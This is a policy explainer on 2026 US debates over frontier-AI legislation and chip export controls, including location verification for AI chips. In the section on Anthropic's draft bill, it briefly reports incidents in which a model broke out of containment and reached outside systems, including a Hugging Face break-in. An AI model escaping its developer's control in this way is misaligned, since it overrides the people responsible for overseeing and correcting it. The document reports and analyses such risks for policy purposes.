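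Gladstone AI, a consultancy, went further in a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, recommending that the government consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants a ban on both open and closed models that are too powerful. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Neither proposal covers ordinary open models.

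### The employees' letter

The day after Amodei's statement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by 29 July and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it. The signatories believe that their companies may be close to automating much of the work of building better AI models. They fear that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Any company or country that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

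The signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow down if they need to, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Gold's headline overstates their position as a call for a slowdown.

People on both sides of the dispute over open weights signed the employees' letter. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Meta had signed the industry letter on its first day, but the chief scientist of its AI division, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter, as did Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president and Berkeley professor who studies AI hacking. Meta declined to comment to Gold. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also lists employees of Microsoft and Mistral, two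 more of the industry letter's first signatories. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed a day after his company was listed among the founders of Nvidia's pro-open Open Secure AI Alliance.

People could support both letters without contradicting themselves, because the employees' statement doesn't mention open weights. But the two aims could conflict later, because an agreement to slow the leading laboratories would be harder to keep if anyone could build on published weights nearly as good as the laboratories' own.

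The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate "to survive". His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in. The list is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but it gives little indication of which law they would support.

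OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter as companies. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. Less than three months later, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's own legislative proposal.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal safety law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is based on the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covers developers that train a model using more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models, publish the results and hire an outside evaluator.

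Under the draft, the government could block a model only to avert an imminent and foreseeable catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

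Critics compared the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the U.S. House in July. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) makes the fullest comparison. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made many of the same points in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

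| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a Commerce licence to assess the largest developers |
| Later rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or safe models | Commerce writes the requirements and updates them |
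| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court in Washington | Stronger emergency shutdown power, according to Bullock |
| State laws | Overrides frontier-AI laws and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risks | Overrides frontier-AI laws, without that bar |
| Where each is stronger | Company security, evaluators' access to information, risks from automated AI research | Licensing, rule-making, shutdown power |

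The FRONTIER Act applies more directly to open weights, listing the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that decided to release a closed model's weights would have to report on the risks again. The act also uses a version of marginal risk, which excludes information that people can already get in similar form from public sources, unless the source is itself an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore couldn't justify a release by pointing to a rival model that already gives the same help.

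Anthropic's June framework would require independent risk evaluations of some companies that the FRONTIER Act would only audit. For example, the framework would require one for a company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue and $2 billion a year in AI research spending. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessment only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. With $6 billion of each over that period, the company would fall short on spending and need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act is stricter for the handful of companies that meet both thresholds.

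Calvin wrote that he was "viscerally angry" at the draft. He objected most to its combination of limits on states and limits on Washington. A court would decide whether to block a model without deferring to Commerce. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably become harder than it is under existing law.

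Bullock objects that under licensing, developers would choose their own evaluators, who would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a state safety law, held Anthropic to its June framework, in which the company had written that Congress should not override state law unless it passed a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The framework included options for blocking further releases by a developer that skipped its evaluations, but the draft, as reported, allows blocking only for an imminent catastrophe.

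There is a case for limiting the government's powers. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered. He noted that the powers Anthropic had weakened were the ones an administration hostile to one company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry. According to CNA, the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz thinks this fear shaped the draft at the expense of safety. He would let the government stop a model and then give the developer a quick hearing. This would limit abuse, though a company could still lose weeks of sales to an unjustified order.

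Mowshowitz reprinted a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework and did not include everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He took the casualty and damage figures from California law, and said it was probably time to reconsider them.

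Cimino also pointed to changes made after the summer's incidents, which would let courts halt a model that a company used only internally and require developers to report any model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. He said OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. A court probably could not have stopped the models involved, because Commerce would have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

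Amodei moved closer to the critics on 30 November, when he published an outline for legislation. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the mandatory tests, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and safeguards had not kept pace. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, though Anthropic planned to try a wait of only 14 days.

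The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Democrats will control both chambers in January, according to Lau and colleagues, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

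## The case for selling American chips abroad without compulsory tracking

Amodei's first proposal for keeping authoritarian governments behind was to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, AMD and their trade associations think broad limits of this kind would hurt the United States more than China. They don't reject all controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in December 2025 that "we support export control" and that American companies should get the best chips first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But he also said China would refuse chips Nvidia deliberately weakened, so American companies should offer "the most competitive chips we can".

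### Do controls strengthen Huawei?

A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, Huawei gains customers whose money funds its next designs and whose engineers find the faults in its software. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Huang says the controls forced an American company to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei.

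A former congressman cited a precedent in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered.

Sales figures partly support the argument. According to the research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. IDC puts Nvidia's share at 34 per cent, but Huang has put it at zero. IDC doesn't specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones, and chip counts are a poor measure of computing power.

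But American controls were not the only cause. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened them by approving sales of the H200, of which Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, or some $54 billion in all. The same week, Chinese officials told customs agents that the chips could not enter and told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*. Beijing had blocked a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, the previous August. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting permission, according to ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report.

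Nvidia's allies can reply that Beijing turned against American chips because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made matters worse by saying that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials took this as an insult, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American limits on AI chips, so lifting the limits would not end its effort to build that industry.

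Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips. It expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025 but well short of demand. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei has raised the price of one chip by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components, Inc. Russia reports. Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, so Huawei's 2026 output would have at most the computing power of 375,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

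This shortage weakens the argument in the short run. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no sale away from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. The argument may be stronger for the 2030s. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 to more than 500,000 by 2030, and the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek expects the bottleneck to ease in about five years. By then it would matter a great deal whether Chinese programmers were used to Nvidia's chips or Huawei's.

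### Is reliance on American chips a form of leverage?

Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving them to another company's chips takes time and money. Huang and his allies argue that customers around the world who build on American chips will keep buying them, along with American software and cloud services, and that Washington can use this dependence. The former congressman adds that buyers are hard to win back once they have invested in a rival system.

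Some evidence supports the case for sales. Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. But DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's chips and software before releasing it in April 2026, and did not give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. In January, Chinese officials regarded American chips as a stopgap and were considering requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set share of domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

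The leverage argument is also hard to reconcile with another of Huang's claims, that restrictions haven't slowed China. Threatening to cut off American chips gives Washington much power only if losing them would seriously harm China, and in that case controls can slow China. A more modest version of the argument avoids the contradiction by proposing that the US sell chips good enough to keep Chinese programmers on CUDA but hold back the best ones. Washington roughly followed that policy when it let China buy the H200, but Beijing mostly refused the offer.

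The case is stronger for sales outside China. Buyers in India or the Gulf have no programme to replace Nvidia on the scale of China's, and Huawei has few chips to spare for them. The satellite precedent also applies to these buyers, because the customers American satellite makers lost were mostly in countries that could have bought from either side.

### The fight over the diffusion rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was published in January 2025 and applied to most of these buyers. Eighteen close allies could buy without limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries faced national caps of roughly 50,000 leading chips each over two to three years. Large cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build abroad without counting toward the caps, but American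 ones had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

Nvidia opposed the whole rule. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it misguided on the day it came out, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, called it a "legal morass", according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang's 'Pit Bull' in D.C. Now He's Playing Defense*. Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, opposed it just as strongly. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that the rule would hand much of the world's chip market to China.

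Microsoft's position was narrower. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the caps, which covered friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India. But he wanted to keep the security standards for data centres, which would cost Microsoft less than a smaller rival because it already ran large, well-guarded sites. He was not asking to sell more chips to China, and a cloud company that wants to build data centres in Poland can oppose caps there while accepting limits on China.

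The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but chipmakers soon faced another proposal that reached well beyond China, the GAIN AI Act. John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the industry, told congressional leaders that the act would extend controls to more than 140 additional countries and to chips for game consoles. He argued that any American who signalled interest in buying could hold up a foreign sale indefinitely, and that foreign customers would turn to more dependable suppliers.

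### Do lost sales cut research?

Designing a new generation of chips costs the same whether a company sells one million or two million, so losing sales raises the design cost per chip. Neuffer wrote that the industry relies on sales abroad to pay for research and for new investment in the United States.

It is hard to believe that Nvidia needed Chinese sales to pay for its research in 2026. In late September it added $150 billion to its share buyback programme, leaving $235 billion to spend by fiscal 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. That total is nearly five times the $50 billion Chinese market that Huang says he had to give up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes buybacks as using "surplus capital after research and development and investment commitments are already met". The Chamber, the country's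 largest business lobby, was defending buybacks by defence contractors. If the same is true of Nvidia, it had already paid for its research without Chinese sales.

The argument is more plausible for companies that have profited less from the AI boom. But regardless of Nvidia's finances, Chinese companies fund Huawei's research when they buy its chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

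### Smuggling and enforcement

Smuggling restricted chips is already illegal, and the industry argues that the government should catch smugglers before it puts new requirements on every honest buyer. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, writes that he wants Congress to give BIS more money and staff instead of requiring chip tracking.

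Investigators can pursue only chips that someone knows are missing, and for years Nvidia maintained that it had no large problem with diversion. When people raised the subject, it often asked them for serial numbers, which outsiders would rarely have. On 1 December 2026 Huang acknowledged to House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had reached China, reversing years of denials, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance*. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, smuggled some of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

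Lawmakers also doubted that anyone at Nvidia was overseeing export compliance. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of it, but that Teter then told them it wasn't really him, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Teter's department handled both compliance and lobbying. Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its chips from bad actors. Two days before Teter's interview, it announced that it was adding compliance executives who would report to Huang.

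Enforcement without tracking depends on checking customers carefully, and Nvidia reportedly lobbied for looser checks. Officials drafting the H200 licence terms in January 2026 wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia asked them to raise the threshold to tens of thousands, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by the news site Semafor. BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions. That October, a military-linked Chinese university on the US blacklist bought H200s, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

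These cases are evidence against the claim that the existing system was working. They don't prove that chips need built-in tracking, because better-staffed investigators or stricter sellers might have stopped the same buyers.

### Objections to compulsory tracking

The industry's first objection is that the technology isn't ready. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Neuffer opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". A server can't ping a chip in a data centre that has no outside connection, and a requirement for new chips wouldn't cover chips already abroad. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had warned them in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fake the results.

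Nvidia's conduct has since weakened this objection. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Unlike a mechanism built into the chip, software that a customer installs can be left off by a smuggler, but a chip that stops reporting gives investigators a reason to visit. According to Bloomberg, the version of the Chip Security Act going into the defense bill would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so such software might satisfy much of it.

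The second objection is about security. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that any hidden way into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because whoever found it could use it. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip for which the US government held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's keys made buyers distrust it. Nvidia compares a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejects the comparison with a phone's location finder because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

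The post is persuasive about kill switches, but the Chip Security Act doesn't require them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, examined a draft of the act barring features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. A chip can report its location without accepting a command to shut down. Nvidia's principle of user control would still rule out a compulsory location check, and a smuggler could turn off an optional one. A compulsory check also needs code that answers outside messages, which attackers could probe for faults, though this risk is smaller than the one Nvidia described.

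The third objection is that compulsory tracking would erode trust in American chips. Days before Nvidia's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20. Flynn thinks allies' worries about American technology are unfounded, but argues that a government tracking mandate would add to them and that Chinese companies would advertise their products as tracking-free. Customers could also reasonably expect Washington to ask for more later. Flynn points out that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of checking what work a chip is doing, which would worry customers more than location checks. CSIS noted that the draft it examined left throttling, or slowing a chip remotely, for further study, and warned that badly designed rules could erode trust.

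It isn't clear how many of these customers would leave. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so a buyer in Brazil who is worried about tracking has few chips without it to choose from for now. Nvidia's new rule requires foreign neoclouds to report to an American company for American audits, which could worry the same customers even if Congress passed nothing.

### How the coalition worked

The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue, its vice-president David Isaacs (2025) told senators, so Congress hears its positions as those of the industry rather than of one company. Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, has sat on its board since 2018. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports claims that he took it over. An unnamed former association official said that he "came to really dominate" it, that people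 grew frustrated with it for merely echoing Nvidia, and that Nvidia struck out lines acknowledging national security concerns. Nvidia replied that Teter is "forthright and engages in respectful back-and-forth" on matters critical to the company. The association didn't respond to CBS.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's public statements only partly fit this account. The former official dates Nvidia's more aggressive turn to the end of the Biden administration, but *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) already called for continued access to the Chinese market in July 2023. In the association's March 2026 statement against the Chip Security Act, Neuffer said he understood why policymakers were concerned about diversion. Nvidia may well have hardened the association's tone and priorities, but other members also sold chips to China and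 had their own reasons to oppose limits.

Nvidia also had direct access to the president. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then Republican senators on the Banking Committee, and within a week Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Teter's team then worked out the licences with BIS. According to Semafor, Teter told more than a dozen officials on a January call about the terms that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang and that "he wants this to go fast". In November 2026 Huang resigned after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. He got his job back 11 days later after Trump intervened, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026). Even so, Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get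 Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling China chips like the H200 would discourage its chipmakers from trying harder to catch up, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*. In January 2026 he endorsed a post accusing Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act of limiting Trump's authority over exports. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Mast had dismissed similar criticism from the activist Laura Loomer as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". Loomer's complaint was mostly about presidential power, which a Trump supporter could care about without prompting from Nvidia.

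It is less clear whether the Chamber of Commerce belongs in the coalition. In its October letter on the defense bill, the Chamber highlights six measures to support, including procurement reform and information-sharing on cyberattacks, but none concerns chip exports. The first two changes it requests concern share buybacks and contractors' rights to technical data.

AMD took a similar position to Nvidia's but asked for less in public. Both companies warned that tighter controls would speed up China's chip industry, and in September 2026 both asked the administration to press Congress over the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts. According to Politico's report, as relayed by Asianet Newsable, they wanted changes to these measures, not a general rollback of controls on China. In December 2025, while Huang was campaigning for better chips, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company already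 had licences for some sales to China and was ready to pay the government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

Intel, which makes many of its own chips in American factories and sells far fewer AI processors than Nvidia, had different priorities. At a House hearing in April 2026, its senior vice-president Jason Grebe asked for faster approval of specialty chemicals used in chip factories and tariff exemptions for imported chipmaking tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026).

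## The case for tight chip controls and location checks

Supporters of tight controls argue that training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips and China makes few of them, so for now the United States and its allies can limit what Chinese developers train. Smuggling and overseas chip rentals weaken that limit. Location checks would help with smuggling but not rentals.

### Does a shortage of chips hold China back?

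Some of the best evidence for Dario Amodei's argument from scaling laws is which chips Chinese developers choose for training. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese companies have also often called the lack of chips their main obstacle, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, though a company that wants to buy more chips has reason to say so.

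The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023. The median estimate in its *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Those figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents in all, or 9 per cent of the world total.

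Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to count against this argument, because it came close to the best American models after nearly four years of controls. Amodei attributes this to distillation, which needs fewer chips. One model doesn't settle the question, because nobody can observe how good K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought all the chips it wanted. Comparing finished models also leaves out how chips limit the number of customers a company can serve and the number of experiments it can run.

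Epoch's figures also help explain why China hawks care about licensed sales as well as smuggling. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. China's computing power would have roughly doubled if Chinese companies had received the two million H200s they had ordered by January 2026, but the Chinese government, rather than the US government, held up the deliveries.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

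Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways and combined the results. One estimate counts chips that left legal supply chains. Epoch listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is unknown, so Epoch assumed that investigators and reporters find between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips, with a midpoint of 25 per cent, a guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this rate, since 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 125,000 at 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

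The other estimate starts from China's grey market. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by annual sales per seller, estimated at about 200 to 12,000 chips. It did a similar calculation for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. After combining the two estimates, Epoch was 90 per cent confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

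Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and Epoch cautions that courts have not tested most of the allegations. In one, the Justice Department accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment specifies only $510 million that reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia took an inventory, it counted about 86,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China.

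| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The better-known CNAS figure of 140,000 chips in 2024 is higher than the one in the table because many of those chips were older than the H100. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used the CNAS assumptions about sellers.

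Customs records offer a more independent check. In Epoch AI's collection *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia would produce such a gap, but so might differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a port. The gap therefore supports the other evidence but doesn't prove much by itself.

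None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, a practice that was generally legal when Epoch wrote. Commerce has since tightened the rules. In May 2026 BIS said it was closing a gap that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy advanced chips. The November rule restricts shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard. A location check can't detect rentals, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is where the exporter said it would be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore argues for know-your-customer rules, under which sellers must verify whom they are serving.

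### How a location check works

BIS can send inspectors to count chips, but its budget is small and smugglers can deceive its inspectors. Prosecutors allege that the men in the Super Micro case repackaged non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). A test that only a real chip can pass would detect such replicas.

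A ping, or delay-based check, is such a test. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number each time, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server times the reply. Because the number changes, nobody can reuse a recorded answer.

If the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took an average of 5 milliseconds each way. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, a centre of the trade in smuggled chips, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

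At the slower speed of signals in optical fibre, the limit would be 1,000 kilometres. The higher speed gives a looser limit, but that limit holds whatever route the signal took.

Ordinary delays, such as a busy network or an indirect cable, can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. If a chip in Singapore took 20 milliseconds to answer, the delay would show only that it was within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes Shenzhen. That would not be evidence of smuggling, and officials would need a faster reply, a closer server or another kind of check to narrow down its location. Using several servers helps, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that measures how far a claimed location falls outside any of the circles. Georgetown University's Center for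 Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Grunewald's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that the software for delay-based checks would cost less than $1 million to develop, plus between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run 100 to 500 servers. Even the higher annual cost is about half a per cent of the $2.4 billion that Eastland reports Nvidia made from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026.

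A determined smuggler might still beat the system by relaying replies to distort the timing or by tampering with the servers. People with physical access to a chip might also extract its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. If there are too few servers, the circles are too wide to rule out many locations. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near countries where diversion is likely, and a registry of where each chip should be. They think a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers evade it.

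The check also works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't track a chip through a port or warehouse, and smugglers often divert chips in transit. A missing response is a useful warning only if the registry is accurate and someone follows up. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video inspections, site visits and random recalls. In a recall, BIS would give an owner a day or two to ship a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace failed chips regularly, so they could probably manage an occasional recall.

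### How Nvidia's software compares

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service, but now requires foreign neoclouds to install it. In its announcement, Nvidia described the software as a way for data centre operators to monitor temperature, power use and performance. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software could also show which country a chip was in (*NVIDIA Software Service Tracks GPU Location*). It works much like the IAPS proposal, by timing messages between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs.

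TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had shipped seven million Hopper and Blackwell processors by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5 per cent of the total. Many of the rest are in the United States, where nobody is proposing to track them, but the software still leaves out a large number elsewhere.

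The software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a vendor's guide. That leaves out Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Epoch thinks Hopper chips made up most of the computing power smuggled in 2024. Researchers have demonstrated a basic location check on H100s, so the limit doesn't seem to be physical.

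The bigger difference is who sets the rules. Nvidia decides which customers must install Fleet Intelligence, and it hasn't disclosed a start date or any penalty for refusing. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would set the rules for all makers of covered chips, and exporters would have to report suspected diversion.

### Who belongs to the coalition

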